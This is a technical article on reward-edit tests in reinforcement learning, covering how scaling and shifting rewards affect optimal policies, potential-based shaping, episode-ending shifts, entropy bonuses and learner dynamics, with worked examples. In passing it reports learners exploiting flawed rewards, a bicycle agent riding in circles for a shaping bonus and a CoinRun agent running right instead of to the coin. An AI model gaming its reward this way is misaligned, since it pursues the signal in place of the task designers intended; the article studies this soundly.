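# Reward-edit tests: does a controller depend on its reward signal, and what would invariance to scaling and shifting show?

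## Where a reward signal can enter a learner, and what it means to edit it

A reward-edit test is meant to find out whether a system's behaviour depends on the numerical reward it learns from, or once learned from. Partway through a run, the experimenter multiplies the reward by a constant or adds a constant to it, changes nothing else, and observes whether the system keeps acting as before.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Designers have a task in mind, such as reaching a target, and write a rule that turns events into numbers, for example by adding points for reaching the target and subtracting points for a collision. The reward signal is the number that the learner receives after each step or episode. It stands in for the task, but a bug, a broken sensor or tampering can make it stop matching the task, so it matters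 whether a controller (the system that selects the actions, whether or not it is still learning) relies on the reward signal or on something else. No published study appears to have run a reward-edit test on both reward-based learners, which compute their updates or choices from the reward signal, and learners that aim at a particular shape of trajectory. Expectations about the outcome therefore rest on derivation and related experiments.

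### The learning loop

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe the basic loop in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, following the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step, the controller takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and a reward follows. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose actions from what it observes, usually a probability for each action in each state.

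Learning aims at a policy with a high expected return, the sum of rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Wibowo and colleagues use a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. The reward is −0.0001 for each move, −10 for hitting an obstacle, and 10 for reaching the target. With γ at 0.99, reaching the target on the twentieth move adds about 8.26 to the return from the start, and reaching it on the fortieth adds about 6.76, so the shorter route has a higher return.

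Many learners also keep a value function V(s), an estimate of the return to expect from state s under the current policy. A common way to improve it is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Some learners keep such an estimate for each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

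### Four routes from reward to action

Some policies take the reward as an input, alongside the state. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, and gave it the new state, the last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it stores what it learns about a new problem in its memory. They tested it on bandit problems, in which each of several levers pays out with its own unknown probability. With ten levers and 100 pulls, the network earned an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random pulling. The payout probabilities were new each time and only the rewards carried information about them, so the network must have used the rewards to beat random pulling, even though its weights did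 not change.

Language models are a looser case. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers into its next prompt, each with a score after the word "Reward". Answers improved over successive rounds with the weights fixed, and they report that performance dropped when the reward was absent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of process "(apparent) reinforcement learning", and some evidence supports the word "apparent". Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave six models the same stored attempts with true, random or reversed rewards. The true rewards helped and also beat both kinds of false ones in only 14 of 360 pairings of task and model. The stored attempts brought no improvement at all in 213 of the pairings, so the fairer figure is 14 of 147, or about one in ten. In a separate measurement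 on one model, attaching a reward shifted the probability of repeating an attempt in the expected direction, but the shift was at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. The two groups used different models and mostly different tasks, so both results may hold. Still, a model that receives a reward in its input may depend on it only weakly.

Reward can also affect behavior during an episode without being an input to the policy, by updating the estimates the policy uses to choose actions. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 estimates the values of two actions in some state at 2.0 and 1.9. It takes the higher-valued action, and the reward plus the discounted next estimate comes to 0.5. The estimate for that action falls to 1.85, so on the next visit to that state, perhaps a few steps later, the learner prefers the other action.

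In actor-critic methods, the actor selects actions using a critic's predictions of their rewards. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, model the actor as optimising only the critic's score, while the critic is trained to match the actual reward. An edit to the reward would then reach the actor only after it had changed the critic.

Other learners update between episodes. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the usual procedure: the model acts through several episodes, a reward function then scores its actions, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the better actions more likely. The essay says the model "never 'sees' the reward". This is true of the standard set-up but, as a reader's comment beneath the essay points out, not of every design. The network of Duan and colleagues is an exception, and it combines the two routes. *Meta-Learning and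 Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that during training the network's weights change only once every K episodes, while its memory adapts throughout them.

Finally, reward may have acted only in the past. A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change. If it also does not take reward as an input, present rewards cannot affect it, even though past rewards shaped it. In the words of the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* recounts an example from the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. The training reward had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally.

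### What counts as a reward edit

A reward edit is a deliberate change to the delivered reward that leaves the rest of the environment as it was. The simplest family is the affine edit. From some step t₀ onward the learner receives

r′ₜ = c·rₜ + b, with c > 0

in place of rₜ. The constant c is the scale and b the shift. If t₀ falls after the episode has begun, it is a mid-episode edit. In the grid, a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 turn the rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target from −0.0001, −10 and +10 into 0.9998, −19 and +21. Their order is the same, but a move that used to cost a little now pays nearly one unit, so it is not obvious that the best policy stays the same.

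Wibowo and colleagues use a broader category, the reward-mechanism shift, which covers any change in the reward that follows a given state, action and next state. Their own experiment includes a change that goes beyond scaling and shifting. At episode 250 of 400, they changed the grid's rewards to −0.1 for a move, −1 for an obstacle and +1 for the target. The obstacle and target rewards shrank tenfold, as they would under a scale of 0.1, but the penalty for a move grew a thousandfold, so no single scale c and shift b could produce all three new rewards.

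All three learning algorithms in the experiment (DQN, A2C and PPO) did worse than in runs without the change. DQN's success rate over the whole run was 0.594, against 0.687 without the change. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the gap over the remaining 150 was about 25 percentage points. Changing the reward numbers directly alters return but not success rate, so the drop in success rate shows that the learners behaved differently. This is good evidence that they depend on reward. The experiment does not show how they would respond to an affine edit, or to one that began in the middle of an episode.

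Editing the delivered reward is also different from changing the displayed score. Many video games show a running score on the screen, and a policy that works from the image can come to use it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this with a trained agent in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They altered the displayed score in four ways, by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changed the agent's play, mostly because it died early, and random scores disrupted play the most. If an experimenter doubled the reward and the doubled total appeared on the screen, the same kind of disruption could occur in an agent with no access to the delivered reward, so a clean edit has to leave the image unchanged.

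A reward edit must also leave the task unchanged. Moving the target to another cell or ending episodes sooner changes the environment, and a controller may respond to that change even if it doesn't use the reward.

The route by which reward enters a learner determines when a clean edit can first have an effect. The timings below are deduced from the order of events in each kind of learner, not measured.

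| Route | Earliest action that an edit from step t₀ can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as an observed input | The action at step t₀ + 1 | The network of Duan and colleagues |
| Updates during the episode | The first action after the next update, which may be at t₀ + 1 | A learner that applies the temporal-difference update at every step |
| Updates between episodes | The first action of a later episode | The procedure in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* |
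| Past training only | None | A frozen policy that observes only the state |

### Reward dependence as a claim about interventions

Reward dependence is the property that changing the reward signal, with all else fixed, would change the controller's actions now or later. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a variable that the experimenter sets by hand, it holds if for some altered reward r′ and some later step u

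P(aᵤ | history up to t₀, do(reward = r′)) ≠ P(aᵤ | history up to t₀, do(reward = r))

"All else fixed" means that the rules of the environment and the learner's starting condition are the same in both runs. The sequence of states cannot also be held fixed, because the two runs will visit different states once one action differs.

High rewards do not show that a controller depends on its reward signal. A controller that heads for the target collects them whether or not the signal influences it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently, and they look for agents by intervening.

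Their small example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows of the change goes left. A rock on the ice would not respond to the change. If the experimenter instead doubles the value of the cheese from 1 to 2, the expected reward is 1.40 for going right and 0.60 for going left, so the mouse still goes right, even though its choice depends entirely on the cheese's value. Reward dependence requires only that some change to the reward alters the actions,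 so a controller can depend on its reward and still act the same after a particular affine edit.

The condition that the mouse knows of the change matters just as much. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is chosen, to which the system can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which it cannot. If the mouse learns only from previous episodes, it cannot adapt to a change within a single episode. Likewise, a learner that updates only between episodes cannot adapt to a mid-episode reward edit until that episode ends.

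Agency in this sense is broader than reward dependence. A controller that plans how to follow a fixed target path would change its steps if the floor turned icy, so it adapts to the consequences of its actions, but it might use no reward. Learners whose objectives are defined in terms of path signatures, which are numerical summaries of a trajectory's shape, may fit this description.

### Why a frozen policy always passes

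If a policy has fixed parameters and observes only the state, its action probabilities depend only on the state. Editing the reward without changing the environment therefore leaves the distributions of states and actions unchanged. This holds for any scale and shift, and also if the experimenter reverses the reward, replaces it with noise or switches it off. It still holds if the policy has a memory of past states, as long as that memory does not record rewards.

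Such a pass is trivial and does not show that the controller has nothing to do with reward, since reward training may have produced all of the policy's behavior. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about a thermostat. An existing thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy.

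A test result therefore applies only to the system as the experimenter has defined its boundary, and the experimenter also has to state which route the test examines. Editing the reward mid-episode and observing only until that episode ends can detect dependence through observed reward or through updates during the episode. To detect dependence through updates between episodes, the experimenter has to keep the edit in place and continue observing after the next update. For a frozen policy that does not observe reward, the only informative experiment is to train it again under the edited reward and compare the two policies.

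## Which reward edits leave the best policy unchanged

A frozen policy passes a reward-edit test because it doesn't use the reward. A controller that only maximises reward can also pass, because many edits change the rewards without changing which policy has the highest expected return. Researchers have identified these edits, mostly to help designers add bonus rewards that speed up learning without accidentally changing the task. Their theorems also predict how an ideal reward maximiser would respond to an edit. This is a controller that has an exact model of the environment's dynamics and rewards, and always follows a policy with the highest expected return.

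### Scaling and shifting in a task that never ends

The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over chance, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Take a continuing task, meaning one with no end point, and replace every reward r with c·r + b. Now try c·Q\* + k as the new action values, for some constant k. The right-hand side becomes

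E[c·r + b + γ max(c·Q\*(s′, a′) + k)] = c·Q\*(s, a) + b + γk

Suppose every reward is multiplied by c and then increased by b, and each optimal action value Q becomes cQ + k. Because c is positive, it can be moved outside the maximum in the Bellman equation. The equation then holds if k = b + γk, where γ is the discount factor, so k = b/(1 − γ). Scaling therefore multiplies every action value by c, and shifting adds b/(1 − γ) to all of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 change two action values from 3 and 2 to 16 and 14, which doubles the gap between them but preserves their order.

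*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) gives the same formula for the shift. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the result for scale and shift together when the learner works from a fixed dataset.

The constant b/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving b at every step forever. Every policy receives it, so the edit preserves the full ranking of policies, not just which one is best. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an edit reverses no preference between two ways of behaving if it multiplies every expected return by the same positive number and adds the same constant.

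### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of safe edits. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over a run of T steps, the potential that the controller gains on arriving in a state cancels against the potential it loses on leaving, once discounting is included. Only the two ends remain:

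γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state approaches zero as the run gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the controller's actions. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives the matching result that each action value becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action does not change.

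Klassen's example is a bicycle on a line of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right. Moving right and then back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating that loop forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds each change in potential to the reward, a move back loses the 3 that the move right gained. The loop then earns −2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

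In a continuing task, a constant shift is a form of potential-based shaping. Setting the potential Φ(s) to −b/(1 − γ) in every state makes the shaping term F equal to b at every step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, a designer cannot be sure an edit outside this family will leave the best policy unchanged without knowing more about the environment.

The theorem does not cover how quickly a learner finds the best policy, and an edit that would not affect an ideal maximiser can still greatly affect a real learner. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses potential-based shaping to guide robot arms and drones through long tasks. Shaping and a new way of encoding the tasks together raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97% in the paper's hardest environment.

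### Edits that keep only the best actions best

Within a single known environment, still more edits are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set. They call an edit from reward R₁ to reward R₂ optimality-preserving if some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. The function Ψ acts as the new optimal value of each state. The old best actions reach that value and all others fall short of it, by any margin.

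In Wibowo and colleagues' grid, hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 10. If moves always succeed and a clear route to the target exists, raising the penalty to 1,000 is optimality-preserving, because the best route never touches an obstacle and the edit only makes bad actions worse. No scale and shift could produce this change, since the other two rewards stay the same.

Another safe edit, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average reward the same. For example, if an action gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, the edit can make it give 2 every time.

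A stricter requirement is to preserve every preference between lotteries over trajectories, not just the best policy. Skalse and colleagues show that this allows only positive scaling, potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions that can never occur.

These results guarantee that the set of best policies stays the same, but not that a maximiser will choose the same policy from it. If two routes to a target are equally good, an ideal maximiser might take one before the edit and the other after it. An experimenter who recorded only the route would mistake this change for a response to the edit.

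### When an episode can end early

The sum b/(1 − γ) assumes that the shift arrives forever. If a run ends after n steps, the shift adds only

b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return then shifts by the same amount. If the controller can influence when the episode ends, a positive shift favors continuing and a negative shift favors stopping.

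Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the controller is three steps from a goal that ends the episode. Going to the goal has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and wandering forever has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The table shows both values under several reward edits.

| Edit | Go to the goal | Wander forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.71 | −10 | Goal |
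| Scale of 2 | −5.42 | −20 | Goal |
| Shift of +0.5 | −1.36 | −5 | Goal |
| Shift of +1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Shift of +2 | 2.71 | 10 | Wander |
| Shift of +2, but +20 on the step that reaches the goal | 17.29 | 10 | Goal |

Scaling doesn't change the preference here because it multiplies both values by the same number. A shift reverses the preference if it is large enough to turn the penalty for each step into a reward. Park and colleagues restrict their result to continuing tasks for this reason, and write that where episodes truly end, invariance to shifts is "neither expected nor desired".

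The last row of the table shows how to repair the shift. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that potential-based shaping in episodic tasks normally requires a potential of zero at every end point. If the potential is −b/(1 − γ) everywhere else, the final step earns an extra b/(1 − γ), here 20, instead of b. This makes up for the later additions of b that the controller misses by finishing, so both options gain exactly 20 over their original values. The repaired edit is no longer a plain shift because the final step receives a different constant.

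An experimenter could easily cause a reversal by accident. The earlier edit to Wibowo and colleagues' grid, with a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, causes one if reaching the target ends the episode and there is no time limit. Before the edit, reaching the target on the twentieth move is worth about 8.26 and wandering forever about −0.01. After it, reaching the target on that move is worth about 34.7 and wandering forever about 100. With a time limit, the best plan would be to wander until the last permitted move and only then step onto the target, so the old behaviour would not return.

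Several groups have run into this problem while trying to learn rewards from people. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of three-state tasks in which the learner can keep moving between two states or enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Adding 2 to every reward in the negative task turns it into the positive one and changes the best policy from stopping at once to never stopping.

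*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in learners that infer a reward from demonstrations. When rewards were always positive, the learners failed in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, an environment where episodes could end in several ways, these rewards led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than a neutral reward did. The experiment compared different reward functions rather than adding a constant to one, so it supports the prediction about shifts only indirectly.

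Data from human comparisons can leave the constant undetermined. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), people compare short segments of behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the probability of their answers, but it can change which policies are optimal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same ambiguity and a remedy, which is to treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. This fixes the zero point because a constant can no longer be added to every transition's reward.

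### Edits that start partway through

So far the edited reward has applied from the first step. If the edit happens mid-episode, we also need to ask whether the controller has advance information about it.

If it does not, the earlier analysis applies from step t₀ onward. All future rewards have the same scale and shift, and rewards already received cannot affect the comparison between future options. In a continuing task, the ideal maximiser therefore carries on as before. Where episodes can end early, scaling still leaves the best policy unchanged, but shifting may change it. In the three-step example, a shift of +2 after the first step makes the controller turn back from the goal, but a shift after the third step is too late to affect its behaviour.

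An edit can change a controller's actions before t₀ only if the controller foresees it, because the controller can then trade rewards before t₀ against rewards after it. Suppose the controller must choose between a reward of 5 now and 8 later, with no discounting. Without an edit, it waits for the 8. If an edit between the two halves all subsequent rewards, the later reward is worth only 4, so the controller takes the 5. Any scale below 5/8 has this effect. A scale above 1 makes waiting more attractive. For example, a controller that would take 10 now over 8 later will wait if the edit doubles the later reward to 16.

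*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies decision problems in which the reward function can change. In these problems, the best action in a given state may depend on how much of the episode is left. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy is to stay put until the last step and then go.

Foreseeing a shift matters less than foreseeing a change of scale. In a continuing task, a shift that begins at t₀ adds the same amount, γ^t₀ · b/(1 − γ), to every policy's return measured from the start, so the best policy does not change. In a task that the controller can end, the best policy can change. Suppose the controller in the three-step example knows that a shift of +2 will begin after nine steps. Wandering then gives a reward of −1 per step for nine steps and +1 per step forever after, for a total return of about −2.25. This is better than the −2.71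 for going to the goal, so the controller turns away at the first step. If the shift begins after ten steps, wandering returns about −3.03, and going to the goal is better.

Potential-based shaping needs some care if it starts partway through. Switching it on at t₀ adds −Φ(s) for whatever state the controller occupies at that moment, so a controller that knows the date has a reason to be in a state of low potential. Muslimani and colleagues prove the underlying condition: shaping preserves the order of all trajectory distributions only if they share the same distribution of starting states. Bahrpeyma describes a solution from Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who allow the potential to change over time and add

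Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The arrival term uses the new potential and the departure term uses the old one, so the sum still cancels. If the edit begins at t₀, the experimenter would add γΦ(s) to the reward for the step into s, the state occupied at t₀. This removes the advantage of being in a particular state when the shaping starts.

### When the learner weighs reward against something else

Many learners maximise reward plus another quantity that the edit does not affect. Positive scaling can then change the best policy, even in a continuing task.

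A common addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its choice of actions random so that it continues to explore. The learner maximises the discounted sum of r + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions. The number α, called the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. After scaling by c, each term becomes

c·r + αH = c·(r + (α/c)H)

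When the objective is reward r plus an entropy bonus αH, where α is the temperature, scaling the reward by a positive constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by c. This is because cr + αH = c(r + (α/c)H), and the c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future entropy bonuses. In a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, this policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Scaling the rewards by 2 raises this to 88%, and scaling them by 0.1 lowers it to 52%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

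Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution leave policies of this type unchanged, but positive scaling does not. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that only the ratio of temperature to reward scale matters. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this to extend an example from a temperature of 1 to any other temperature, by multiplying the rewards by the new temperature. The same fact limits what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats scale and temperature as inseparable and sets the temperature to 1 by convention.

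Experiments also support the temperature effect. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used learner with an entropy bonus, varied the reward scale on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot. The policy became nearly uniform and performed badly with small rewards, while with large rewards it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on poor solutions because it had stopped exploring. The experiments compared whole training runs at different scales, so they show that scale affects this learner, but not how fast it would respond to an edit within an episode.

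According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern implementations usually tune the temperature automatically to keep the policy at a target level of entropy, which may hide the effect of scaling the reward. If the reward doubles and the temperature then doubles too, the ratio of reward to temperature returns to its old value, and so does the best policy. An experimenter who checked the policy only after this adjustment would find no change, even though the learner had responded to the edit.

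A penalty applied outside the reward signal has a similar effect. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 3 for a delivery and its controller subtracts 2 for energy use. The net value is 1, so the robot delivers. If the experimenter halves the reward but not the energy penalty, the net value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the robot stays where it is. If the energy penalty were part of the reward signal, the edit would halve both and the robot would still deliver.

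Park and colleagues study a case in which the outside term rewards a policy for imitating the actions in its dataset. An established method keeps value and imitation in balance by dividing the value term by the average size of the action values. This cancels a change of scale but not a shift. At their usual discount factor of 0.995, adding 1 to every reward adds 200 to every action value. If the values previously averaged 20, the divisor grows to 220 and the value term falls to one eleventh of its former weight. Park and colleagues instead divide by the average size of the advantage, which is the difference between an action's value and the value of its state. The 200 cancels in that difference, so their update is invariant to both scale and shift in continuing tasks. Their learner computes its updates entirely from rewards and recorded actions, and they deliberately made it insensitive to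 affine edits.

### An ideal maximiser beside a controller that ignores reward

Suppose two controllers are three steps from the goal in the earlier example. One perfectly maximises the reward it receives, and the other walks to the goal whatever the reward. If the experimenter doubles all rewards after the first step, both keep walking. In a continuing task, they would also behave alike after a shift if both had been following the same best policy before it. Unchanged behaviour after an affine edit therefore does not distinguish a controller that depends entirely on reward from one that ignores it.

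A shift of +2 after the first step separates them, because only the maximiser turns away from the goal. The experimenter therefore has to choose the task as carefully as the edit, so that the edited reward makes different actions best. Unlike the ideal maximiser, real learners first have to discover the new rewards, and they can also react for a while to edits that leave the best policy unchanged.

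## What scaling and shifting do to learners that use reward

Real learners can react for a while even to a harmless edit because they correct their old estimates one reward at a time. In the meantime, some estimates reflect the new rewards and others still reflect the old ones.

### A greedy learner with two options

Take a learner that chooses again and again between option A, which always pays 1.0, and option B, which always pays 0.8. It has already learned both values correctly. It is greedy, meaning that it always takes the option with the higher estimate. After each choice it applies the temporal-difference update to that option's estimate Q, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no later states to consider:

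Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

This is Q-learning in its simplest form.

Now the experimenter subtracts 1 from every reward, so A yields 0 and B would yield −0.2. The learner keeps choosing A, and its estimate for A falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. Its estimate for B stays at 0.8 because it has not tried B since the edit. After three choices of A, B has the higher estimate and the learner switches. If the experimenter instead halves the rewards, the estimate for A falls more slowly, to 0.95, 0.905, 0.865, 0.828 and 0.795, and the learner switches after five choices.

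| Edit | New reward for A | New reward for B | Choices of A before the first switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Scale of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Shift of −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Shift of −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No switch |
| Scale of 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | No switch |
| Shift of +1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | No switch |

After the shift of −1, the learner's switch to B is temporary. The first choice of B lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.7, which is below A's estimate of 0.729, so the learner goes back to A. It then moves between the two options as one estimate drops below the other. A's estimate approaches 0 from above, while B's approaches −0.2. Once B's estimate is below 0, it stays below A's. The learner chooses B 16 times in the first 65 choices after the edit and never after that.

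The final ranking stays the same because each estimate ends up at the edited reward for its option, and the edit keeps those rewards in order. Behaviour changes temporarily only because the learner corrects its estimate for A before its estimate for B. An experimenter who started recording at the 66th choice would see the learner choose A every time, as it did before the edit.

The disturbance continues longer in a task with lasting consequences. If the same two options keep returning and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimates start at 10 and 9.8. After a shift of −1, the learner still first switches after three choices of A, when A's estimate has fallen to 9.703. But each choice now lowers an estimate by only about 1%, instead of removing 10% of the remaining error, and the estimates have much further to fall.

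A test that raises the rewards can fail to detect that the learner depends on them. If the rewards double, or rise by 1, A gives a reward of 2.0. The learner's estimate for A climbs to 1.1, then 1.19, and continues towards 2.0, while its estimate for B stays at 0.8. The gap widens, so the learner never tries B. Its estimates have changed a great deal, but its actions are the same as those of a controller that ignores reward. Occasional random choices would hardly help, because trying B once after the rewards double raises the estimate for B only to 0.88.

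The learner switches only if the edit lowers the current option's reward below its existing estimate for the other option. A shift of −0.1 is not enough, because A's reward is still 0.9, which is above 0.8. Doubling lowers negative rewards. A learner that has settled on an option with a reward of −0.8 over one with a reward of −1.0 would switch after three choices, because doubling lowers the first option's reward to −1.6 and those three choices bring its estimate down to −1.017.

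### Shifts and exploration

When the learner leaves A for B, it is exploring, since it gathers new information about an option it had stopped trying. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* explains why shifts have this effect. If a learner's estimates start near zero, adding b to every reward is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and lowering the starting estimates by b/(1 − γ). A negative shift therefore makes the starting estimates too high. Each action the learner tries turns out worse than estimated, so it switches to untried actions, which now look better. With a positive shift, the starting estimates are too low, and the learner tends to stay with the first action that gives a reasonably high reward.

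The paper's experiments are consistent with this. Negative shifts helped DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, explore in a set of navigation and control tasks. Positive shifts helped learners that work from a fixed dataset, where favouring actions that the data do not cover is risky.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, compared six fixed reward shifts. They trained a variant of DQN to adjust a search algorithm as it looked for a hidden string of bits, and measured the average number of evaluations the search needed, divided by the length of the string. For 200-bit strings, shifts of +1, +3 and +5 all gave about 7.89, while shifts of −1, −3 and −5 gave 6.58, 5.98 and 5.67. The optimal policy needs 5.61. For 100-bit strings, a shift of −3 also made the learned policy change much more between its evaluations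 during training, which is direct evidence of exploration.

Exploration may not account for the whole improvement, because Nguyen and colleagues may also have improved the task. Each episode ends when the search succeeds or reaches a step limit, so a negative shift subtracts more from the total reward the longer the search takes.

These experiments applied each shift throughout training. In the two-option example, a shift introduced after learning affects behavior in the same direction. A downward shift makes the learner try the other option, and an upward shift keeps it on its current one.

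### Policy gradients with and without a baseline

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, the update after an action a in state s is proportional to

G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The action therefore becomes more likely if G is positive and less likely if G is negative.

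Suppose the learner chooses A and B with equal probability, and a single parameter sets its preference for A. The gradient term for that parameter is +0.5 when the learner takes A and −0.5 when it takes B. With rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, the updates are +0.5 and −0.4 before multiplying by the learning rate. Their average is +0.05, which favours A.

After a shift of −2, the rewards are −1.0 and −1.2, and the updates become −0.5 and +0.6. The average update is still +0.05, but each choice of A now makes A less likely. After a shift of +10, the updates are +5.5 and −5.4. The average is again +0.05, but the spread is about twelve times as large as before the edit. In this task, a shift does not change the expected update, but it can push an individual run in either direction for some time.

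Most modern methods reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return. With a baseline of 0.9, both updates in the example are +0.05. If the rewards then shift by −2, the baseline is wrong at first, and the updates are −0.95 and +1.05. Once the baseline has fallen to −1.1, both updates return to +0.05. The effect of the shift is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the baseline adapts.

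Scaling differs from shifting because the baseline never cancels it. Halving the rewards and the baseline halves the size of every update without changing its direction, just as halving the learning rate would. A learner that has already settled on an action may not change its behavior at all.

### Methods that remove scale and shift

The size of the reward often has nothing to do with the task, so designers build learners that adjust for it. A common method keeps a running mean m and a running standard deviation s of the rewards, and learns from (r − m)/s. Once the statistics have caught up with an affine edit, the mean is cm + b and the standard deviation is cs, so the learner receives

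(cr + b − cm − b)/(cs) = (r − m)/s

which is the value it received before the edit. Until then, it receives (cr + b − m)/s. A mid-episode edit is visible to such a learner for as long as the statistics are out of date.

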